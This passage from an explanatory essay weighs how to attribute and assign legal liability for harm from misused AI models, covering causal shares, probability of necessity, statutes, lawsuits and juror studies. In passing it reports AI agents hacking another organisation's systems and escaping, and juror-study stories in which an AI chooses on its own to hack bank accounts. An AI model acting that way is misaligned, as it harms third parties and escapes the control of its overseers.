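The two approaches can also give different results in the running example. Of the 40 attacks that succeed each year with the unguarded capable model, ten would have succeeded without it. If those ten attackers used the model anyway, its help could still be an actual cause of their success, just as the heart attack was the cause of Batman's death. In that case, the model would be a cause of all 40 successful attacks, even though it raised the yearly total by only 30.

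### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The shares that the simple counterfactual test gives to different causes can overlap. The unguarded capable model adds $30 million a year to the baseline. Capability has an attributable share of 100%, because removing it would remove the whole amount. Missing safeguards have a share of 83%, because adding them would remove $25 million, so the two shares total 183%.

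An account of causation that Kenneth Rothman introduced to epidemiology explains why this is not a mistake. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable. Each condition is a component cause, and removing any one stops that set from producing the outcome. Successful attacks with the unguarded capable model fall into three groups.

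| Successful attacks per year | Needed the capable model | Needed safeguards to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 25 | Yes | Yes |

The two shares, $30 million and $25 million, add up to more than the $30 million of added harm because both include the 25 attacks in the last row.

Rothman and Greenland illustrate the same overlap with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases a year per 100,000. If they didn't smoke there would be 3, and if they didn't drink there would be 4. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of their cases and drinking for 67%.

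The sum has no upper limit, because we can always name more component causes. Every attack needs an attacker, so attackers account for another 100% of the added harm and bring the total to 283%. Many attacks also need a victim who hasn't installed a security update.

Ignoring the overlap leads to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused up to 40% of cancer. Critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that much less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because one case of cancer can have several causes. It would be the same mistake to argue that attackers account for all the harm they do, so none is left to attribute to the company whose model they used.

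The apparent main cause of an outcome can also depend on which causes vary among the cases being compared. Some chickens develop yellow legs, but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will think the trait is genetic, while a farmer who feeds different kinds of corn to one susceptible breed will think it comes from the diet. Similarly, someone who compares equally capable AI models with different safeguards may conclude that harm depends mainly on safeguards, while someone who compares unguarded models of different capability may conclude that it depends mainly on capability.

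Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable for the shares of harm attributed to each cause to add up to more than 100%, as Columbia Public Health notes in *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. Such totals are acceptable for deciding what to fix, since each share is the proportion of harm that would disappear if we removed that cause alone, but they don't help in deciding how much each responsible party should pay.

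### The Shapley division

To divide a harm among its causes, we need shares that add up to the total. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed, and the same rule can divide a harm. We introduce the causes one at a time and note how much harm each one adds. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds over every possible order.

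In the running example, the starting point is the weak model with safeguards, which is associated with the baseline harm of $10 million.

| Order | Added by capability | Added by missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first | $5 million | $25 million |
| Missing safeguards first | $30 million | $0 |
| Average | $17.5 million | $12.5 million |

The shares now add up to $30 million, and they have a simple interpretation in Rothman's account. The five attacks that needed only the capable model count entirely towards capability. The 25 that needed both causes count half towards each, so the shares are 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 for capability and 12.5 for missing safeguards.

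The equal split is an assumption about fairness that the causal model does not support. The Shapley division does not account for differences in the time involved or in intent. A filter might take a week to install, while the capability took years to build, and one cause might be an oversight and the other a deliberate choice.

The result also depends on how we list the causes. If we include the attackers, we divide the harm from the 25 attacks among three causes and the harm from the five between two. Capability's share falls to about $10.8 million and missing safeguards' share to $8.3 million, while the attackers receive $10.8 million of the added harm and the whole $10 million baseline. Dividing one cause into two also changes the shares. Suppose the missing safeguards were refusal training and a filter, either of which would have kept harm down to $15 million. If we leave out the attackers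 and list these two safeguards separately, each receives $8.3 million. The total harm is the same, but together they receive $16.7 million instead of $12.5 million, and capability's share falls to $13.3 million.

The Shapley division also depends on the starting point. Someone who thinks the company was entitled to release the capable model, provided it had safeguards, would start from $15 million instead of $10 million. They would then attribute the remaining $25 million entirely to the missing safeguards. The division therefore needs a default, just as the definitions of harm do.

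### Was the model necessary for one attack?

Yearly totals don't tell a particular victim whether the model made the difference. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without a possible cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. For a successful attack with the unguarded capable model, the obvious estimate is the attributable share:

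(4% − 1%) / 4% = 75%

For the guarded model it is

(1.5% − 1%) / 1.5% ≈ 33%

Safeguards lower this figure because they stop many of the attacks that needed the model's help, and most of the remaining attacks would have succeeded without it.

Tian and Pearl show that the attributable share equals the probability of necessity under two conditions. The first is no confounding, which means that people who use the model would have succeeded as often without it as people who don't use it. The second is no prevention, which means that the model never causes an attempt to fail.

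If there is no confounding but the model can prevent some successes, the attributable share is only a lower bound on the probability of necessity. In the extreme case, the 40 people who succeed with the unguarded model would all have failed without it, while ten others who would have succeeded with a search engine follow the model's bad advice and fail. The success rates are still 4% with the model and 1% with a search engine, yet the model was necessary for every success with it. The probability of necessity could therefore be anywhere from 75% to 100% for the unguarded model, and from 33% to 100% for the guarded one. Repeating the trial with more people wouldn't narrow these ranges, because nobody can attempt the same attack both with and without the model. Bad advice is a realistic possibility, as the novices at Los Alamos found.

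A cause can make an outcome rarer overall and still be necessary for most of the cases that follow it. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example. In one half of a population, a treatment raises the rate of the outcome from 10% to 40%. In the other half, it lowers the rate from 80% to 10%, so the overall rate falls from 45% to 25%. But if 100 people take the treatment, 50 from each half, about 20 of the 25 who have the outcome will come from the first half, and at least 15 of those 20 would not have had it without the treatment. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 15/25, or 60%.

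Knowing whether an attacker is a novice or an expert can settle whether the model was necessary. In the earlier split of the running example, no novice succeeds without the capable model, so the model was certainly necessary for any novice who succeeded. If the model makes no difference to experts, it was never necessary for an expert's success. The 75% figure is an average that applies when the investigator knows nothing about the attacker.

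Confounding can bias the attributable share in either direction. If the most determined attackers choose to use the model, their determination explains part of their success, so a simple comparison of users with non-users overstates how necessary the model was. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show that the estimate can also be too low, even with data from a randomised trial.

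In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. The attributable share is 2/16, or 12.5%, so the manufacturer seems to have a good defence. But outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 who take the drug die, and 28 of 1,000 who avoid it die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The people who avoided it account for all 28 deaths, so both drug users who died would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

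The trial missed this because terminally ill patients avoided the drug when they had a choice. AI misuse could follow a similar pattern. If skilled attackers prefer their own tools, most people who use a model will be novices who need it, and a trial that included both groups would understate how often the model was necessary. To correct the estimate, investigators would need to know how often attackers succeed without the model, and few records of this exist.

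A different problem arises when a cause brings a harm forward in time. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred during the study period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure contributed to the disease. They imagine 24 soldiers who develop leukaemia in the 20 years after a nuclear test, six of them in the last five years. If radiation brought every case forward by five years, only those six (25%) are excess cases, but all 24 are etiologic cases. If radiation instead caused six cases and had no effect on the others, those six are both the excess cases and the etiologic cases. Even a perfect comparison with unexposed soldiers would show six excess cases in both scenarios.

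A model can bring attacks forward in the same way. In the time-cost version of the running example, an attack takes 40 weeks without AI and 10 weeks with the unguarded model. Without the model, 30 of the 40 successful attackers would have given up, and the other ten would have succeeded 30 weeks later. The model accounts for 30 excess attacks, or 75% of the total, but it contributed to all 40. The delay might have mattered to those ten attackers' victims, who would have had more time to fix their systems.

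Counting every etiologic case has its own drawback, because it treats a death hastened by ten seconds like one hastened by many years. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether it shortened his life by ten seconds or by 70 years. So neither measure is a good basis for compensation unless we also know how much time the victim lost.

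The answer can also depend on whether outcomes are truly random. The calculations above assume that each attempt has a fixed result with the model and a fixed result without it, even if nobody knows what they are. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers outcomes that remain random even when all their causes are fixed. If there are also no hidden causes, an attack's success with the model gives no information about how it would have gone without it. The probability of necessity is then the ordinary chance of failure without the model, which is 99% in the running example.

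That figure doesn't mean the model did more damage than we thought. By the same reasoning, a model that raised an expert's chance of success only from 4% to 5% would still have a 96% probability of necessity, because 96% of attempts without it would fail. The assumption of no hidden causes is also unrealistic, since attackers differ in skill and patience. But the jump from 75% to 99% shows that we can't tell from success rates alone what would have happened in a single case.

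### When another model would have served

Suppose two companies each offer an equally capable model without safeguards, and attackers are willing to use either. Harm is $40 million a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers switch to the other and harm stays the same. Each model therefore has an attributable share of zero under the counterfactual test, even though withdrawing both would reduce harm to $10 million. The shares add up to zero because either model is enough for an attack, whereas they added up to 183% in the earlier example, where an attack needed both causes.

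The test for actual causation gives a more sensible result. It attributes each attack to the model the attacker used, because we can hold fixed that the attacker didn't use the other one. If three-quarters of the attacks that needed a model used the first company's, that company's share is $22.5 million and the other's is $7.5 million. The division is less clear if an attacker got the same answer from both models. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calls such a case overdetermination, in which the conditions for two sufficient causes are complete at the same moment.

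The Shapley division assigns each company $15 million of the harm, regardless of which model attackers prefer. If a third company releases a similar model, each company's share falls to $10 million, so the first two appear less responsible even though the total harm hasn't changed.

Replaceable models are a test case for company policies that judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other tools and models. Such a policy might allow a company to release a model, or relax its safeguards, if similar help is already available elsewhere. In effect, the policy applies the counterfactual test and treats rivals' behaviour as fixed.

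The case for such a clause rests on consequences. If a rival's unguarded model will stay available whatever the company does, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives honest users of a useful product. Strict filters on the second model would likewise inconvenience researchers without stopping attackers. Anthropic reasoned this way in the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. Marginal risk is the right quantity for predicting what one release will change.

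But it is a poor rule for attributing harm. Both companies in the example can use the clause to excuse themselves, so neither is responsible for the $30 million. If they release their models one after the other, the rule assigns the whole amount to the first company and none to the second, even if most attackers later prefer the second model. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, but few people would conclude that the drone did them no harm.

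Small increases in harm can also add up. Suppose 30 companies release models one after another, and each model adds $1 million of yearly harm to what was already possible. A rule that allowed up to $2 million of added harm per release would approve all 30, even though together they would raise yearly harm from $10 million to $40 million.

The clause also depends on rivals' models remaining available and unguarded. Suppose the first company offers its model through a controlled service, and the second publishes its model's weights on the grounds that this adds no risk. A month later, the first company installs safeguards. The safeguards would have averted $25 million of harm a year, but they avert none because attackers switch to the published weights. Assuming complete displacement, the second release added no harm on the day it happened, but it removed the chance to reduce harm later.

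One remedy is to compare every model with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI does for biological and chemical weapons. If neither model existed at that date, both companies in the example would have to count the full $30 million, and neither could cite the other's model as a reason to count less. However, a fixed date can require safeguards that no longer prevent any harm, and this becomes more likely as the date gets further in the past.

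Another remedy is to ask what would have happened if all the companies relying on the same excuse had acted differently together. In the example, harm would have been $30 million lower, and that amount can be divided by use or by the Shapley rule. This joint test doesn't help a company decide what to do when it can't influence its rivals, so marginal risk remains useful for that decision. But the joint test prevents two companies from each citing the other's model as proof that their own did no harm.

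## Who is held responsible in law and in public judgement

A party's causal share of a harm does not determine how responsible it is. Responsibility also depends on what the party owed to others, what it could foresee and what it could have done. The shop that sold an attacker a laptop is one of the causes of the attack, but nobody would expect it to pay for the damage. Suppose one company releases a capable model without safeguards after its own tests showed the danger. Another company guards an identical model carefully, but spies steal the weights and publish them. Each model adds $30 million of harm a year, yet most people would hold the first company far more responsible.

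### From cause to legal responsibility

American courts generally require a negligence claim to establish five separate elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, a close enough connection between the breach and the injury, and damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain these elements in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of mock jurors.

To decide factual causation, courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This is the same counterfactual test as before, but a negligence claim applies it only to the breach. If offering a capable model is lawful and the breach is leaving out safeguards, the right comparison is with the same model with reasonable safeguards. In the running example, safeguards would have stopped 25 of the 40 successful attacks, so the breach was a but-for cause of 62.5% of them.

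A failure to take precautions can be a cause, provided the defendant had a duty to take them. Without that condition, every bystander who might have stopped a crime would be liable for it. The victim also has to show that the precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if a filter would only have delayed a patient attacker.

Proximate cause limits liability to harm that is reasonably foreseeable. A company that leaves out a cybersecurity filter can foresee that criminals will break into computer systems, but it can't reasonably foresee that an employee sent home during the resulting shutdown will crash a car on the way, even though the filter would have prevented the crash.

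Misuse always involves a later wrongdoer, and a deliberate crime can relieve earlier parties of liability if it counts as a "superseding cause". But courts often refuse to treat a crime this way when it was foreseeable, especially if the earlier party neglected a precaution meant to prevent it. A landlord who leaves a front door unlocked after several burglaries can't easily escape liability for the next one by blaming the burglar. Safeguards against misuse exist because some users have bad intentions, so a developer would struggle to argue that misuse in general was unforeseeable. This would be even harder to argue if the abuse was already public, as in the Grok case.

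A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen a particular attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's response to a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

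### More likely than not

In most civil cases, the person suing must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. When the only evidence of causation is statistical, this standard turns into a rule about relative risk, the risk with the suspected cause divided by the risk without it. Under the conditions set out earlier for equating the attributable share with the probability of necessity,

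probability of necessity = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

An exposure accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people only if the relative risk exceeds 2. Some courts therefore look for a doubled risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk.

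In the running example, the relative risk for the unguarded model is 4, which means a 75% probability that the model caused the victim's harm, so the victim would pass the test. For the guarded model, the relative risk is only 1.5 and the probability is about 33%, so the victim would fail.

The table shows what the company would pay if every victim sued, had only these statistics as evidence of causation, and could prove the rest of the claim. It leaves out any payment by the attackers.

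| | Total harm | Harm added by the model | Company pays under "more likely than not" | Company pays in proportion to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded capable model | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| Guarded capable model | $15 million | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |

The second row shows the main objection to the rule. Five of the 15 victims would have escaped harm without the model, but none can prove they are one of the five, so all 15 get nothing. The rule also makes the company with the unguarded model pay $10 million for attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

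Paying each victim in proportion to the probability would correct both totals. Some American courts do something similar when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery. They award damages for the lost chance, even if it was below 50%. But everyone would receive the wrong amount. Each victim of the guarded model would get a third of their loss, although five deserve full compensation from the company and ten deserve nothing from it.

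Many cases will have better evidence than averages. A chat log might show that a novice needed the model's help at every step, which could raise the probability of necessity well above one-half even for a guarded model. A court that strictly required doubled risk and considered only the statistics would dismiss such a case. The requirement is also too strict when a model makes some attempts fail, because the attributable share is then only a lower limit on the probability of necessity.

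### How two statutes describe a model's contribution

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models, use looser causal language. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

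This wording may cover more than the but-for test, because a model could contribute materially to an attack that would have succeeded without it. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model (a category that includes the large models behind chatbots). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing. This avoids part of the problem of replaceable causes.

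The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. Harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions closely match the legal steps above. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53.

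Neither law gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue the developer, so compensation still depends on ordinary liability law. The laws' definitions determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose, and state officials enforce those duties with fines.

### Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths

Courts are now testing that law in suits over deaths and psychological harm. The person who died was usually the user and had not set out to harm anyone else, so most of these suits are not misuse cases. They still raise the question of whether a company is responsible for a missing or weak safeguard.

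The largest group of lawsuits is in San Francisco. A California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits mainly allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

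OpenAI and the families suing it still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. The families argue that it is a defective product because OpenAI designed it for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in a separate case against Character.AI, another chatbot company. That case was settled, so it did not establish whether the chatbot caused the death at issue.

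One of the San Francisco suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient for a child, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. To prove causation, the family would have to show that one of these steps would probably have saved him.

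The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in California in 2025, allege that OpenAI weakened a safeguard. They say it first instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then instructed them to continue the conversation. This kind of claim makes the comparison easier to define because the company had already used the precaution. OpenAI replied that Adam had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk years earlier. OpenAI disputes both whether ChatGPT made the difference and who was at fault.

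A few cases involve harm to other people. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned overlap with cases in state courts and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the same month a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, which shows that a court can require a safeguard before anyone has proved what caused past harm.

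State governments have sued on different grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight states filed on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also say that some guardrails are easy to get around and that the company released models without enough testing. A claim that a company misled the public generally depends less on proving what caused a particular death.

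### How people judge the user, the AI and the developer

Many of these disputes could reach a jury, and jurors bring their own ideas about causation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes five online experiments on such ideas. The first had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each, all from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story about an AI system hacking hundreds of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the harm would have been without each party's contribution.

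The researchers varied who chose to commit the crime. Some versions also included a developer that had behaved badly before release. The table gives average causality ratings.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not in story |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | Not in story |
| AI chooses both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 | Not in story |
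| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer had skipped tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

The first and fourth stories describe misuse. In the fourth, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer almost as much a cause of the harm as the criminal user, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They blamed the user more (88 against 78) but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 71).

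These ratings did not follow the but-for test. In the same story, participants gave the user the highest rating for causality, but they rated the harm as more likely without the user's contribution (59) than without the developer's (29). They may have assumed that another criminal would have made the same request, while still regarding this user as a major cause because he intended the crime.

In the stories where the AI chose to hack the bank, the user's rating fell from 51 to 38 when the story included a developer. The comparison is imperfect because that version also said the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The user's rating then fell to 25, although he had done nothing different. As with the Shapley division, the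 result can depend on how someone lists the causes, even though participants' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

The experiments suggest that jurors would not automatically excuse a developer because a criminal acted later. But participants read one short story with undisputed facts, heard no lawyers or legal instructions, and did not discuss their answers. A real case would often depend on facts that participants were given in the story, such as what the developer knew. The ratings can show which arguments people may find natural, but not how often a developer would lose in court.

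### Where blame goes when the law excludes the AI

People can blame an AI for harm, but a court can't make it pay because it is not a legal person. To test what happens to that blame, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in two of four stories about accidental harm, involving a voice-cloning scam, a diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted files. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and divided the 100% again without it.

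In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story, making 97 such judgements in total. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI's share later went to the victim or the user rather than the company. This can reduce the victim's compensation, either because the victim's own share of the fault rises or because the user can't afford to pay.

However, much of this shift could be arithmetic. One participant gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Removing the AI and scaling up the other shares in proportion gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, so the victim and user receive more fault even though the participant's view of them has not changed. When the researchers allowed for this, the victim or user still gained fault in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). The 73% figure indicates a problem only if the company ought to take on all of the AI's fault,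 as an employer generally does for an employee's negligence.

How much the company pays also depends on how a state divides damages between defendants. Suppose a victim loses $1 million and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the company and 80% to the user. Under proportionate liability, the company pays $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $1 million from the company, which can then try to recover the other $800,000 from the user. The difference would matter greatly in misuse cases because attackers are often hard to find or have no money.

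In the last round, the researchers explained the payment rules and showed participants how much each party would owe. Some rules had thresholds. Under one, a company could be liable for everything once its share reached 51%. Only 10 of 258 judgements crossed the relevant threshold after participants learned of such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified the change with an assumption that was not in the story.

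Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless companies and users without many jurors inventing fault to help victims. They studied only accidents, and their proposal covers only unintentional harm. Jurors might assign nearly all the fault to a deliberate attacker. Real juries also deliberate together and never receive a form that lists the AI, so the experiment shows how one person might shift blame but not how a verdict would change.

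### Would liability improve safeguards?

The case for liability is that, without it, a company pays for safeguards while potential victims receive much of the benefit. If the company in the running example had to pay for all the harm its model added, installing safeguards would cut its bill for harm from $30 million a year to $5 million. It would then have a financial reason to install them if they cost less than $25 million a year. The company can also insure against the remaining harm and spread the cost across its customers, whereas a single victim may be ruined.

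The "more likely than not" rule gives the company a cruder incentive than proportional payment, which would reward each reduction in the success rate. With only statistical evidence, the company would pay for every successful attack if the success rate were even slightly above 2%, and for none if it were 2% or lower. It would have a strong reason to reduce the rate from 4% to 2%, but no further reason to reduce it to 1.5%, even though that would prevent another $5 million of harm a year.

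The argument against liability is that it may make a company afraid of what its own tests reveal, because a record showing that staff knew about a danger helps a victim prove that the harm was foreseeable. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI cite the company's admissions about an incident in which its agents hacked another organisation's systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four groups against five AI developers, opens with an escape of OpenAI's agents and the wider investigations that followed. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to investigate less or say less.

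Avoiding tests would not reliably protect a company, however, because negligence law also covers dangers that a careful company should have discovered. In experiments by Carro and Lagnado, developers who skipped tests fared no better than those who ignored the results. The experiments did not include a developer that tested properly and fixed what it found, so they don't show whether the public would give it credit. Keeping test results private also makes it harder for victims to discover that they have a claim, so companies may have more reason to withhold results than to avoid testing.

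Lawmakers can reduce that pressure by making some disclosure compulsory, as SB 53 does for safety plans and serious incidents. They could also limit the use of safety tests as evidence in court. American federal courts already bar victims from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly so that companies will not be afraid to make repairs. Extending this protection to pre-release tests would encourage candour, but it could exclude the best evidence against a company that knew of a danger and did nothing.

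Liability may also make companies too cautious. They would pay for harm but receive only part of the benefit when a model helps a researcher, so they might block too many legitimate requests. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint and several liability could slow development, especially at smaller companies, but they think the stronger incentives for safety justify this. If attackers can switch to open-weight models whose developers the courts cannot reach, some of that slowdown would not improve safety.

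The European Union has chosen broader liability. Its new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product and apply strict liability to products released from 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove that the company was careless, so companies will gain less from not knowing about a danger. Victims will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

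Liability is most likely to improve safeguards against frequent harms that investigators can trace to a particular model, such as fraud or harassment. It gives companies less incentive to prevent a catastrophe. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it consider at most a tenth of the loss. For harms on that scale, duties that apply before release matter more than compensation afterwards.
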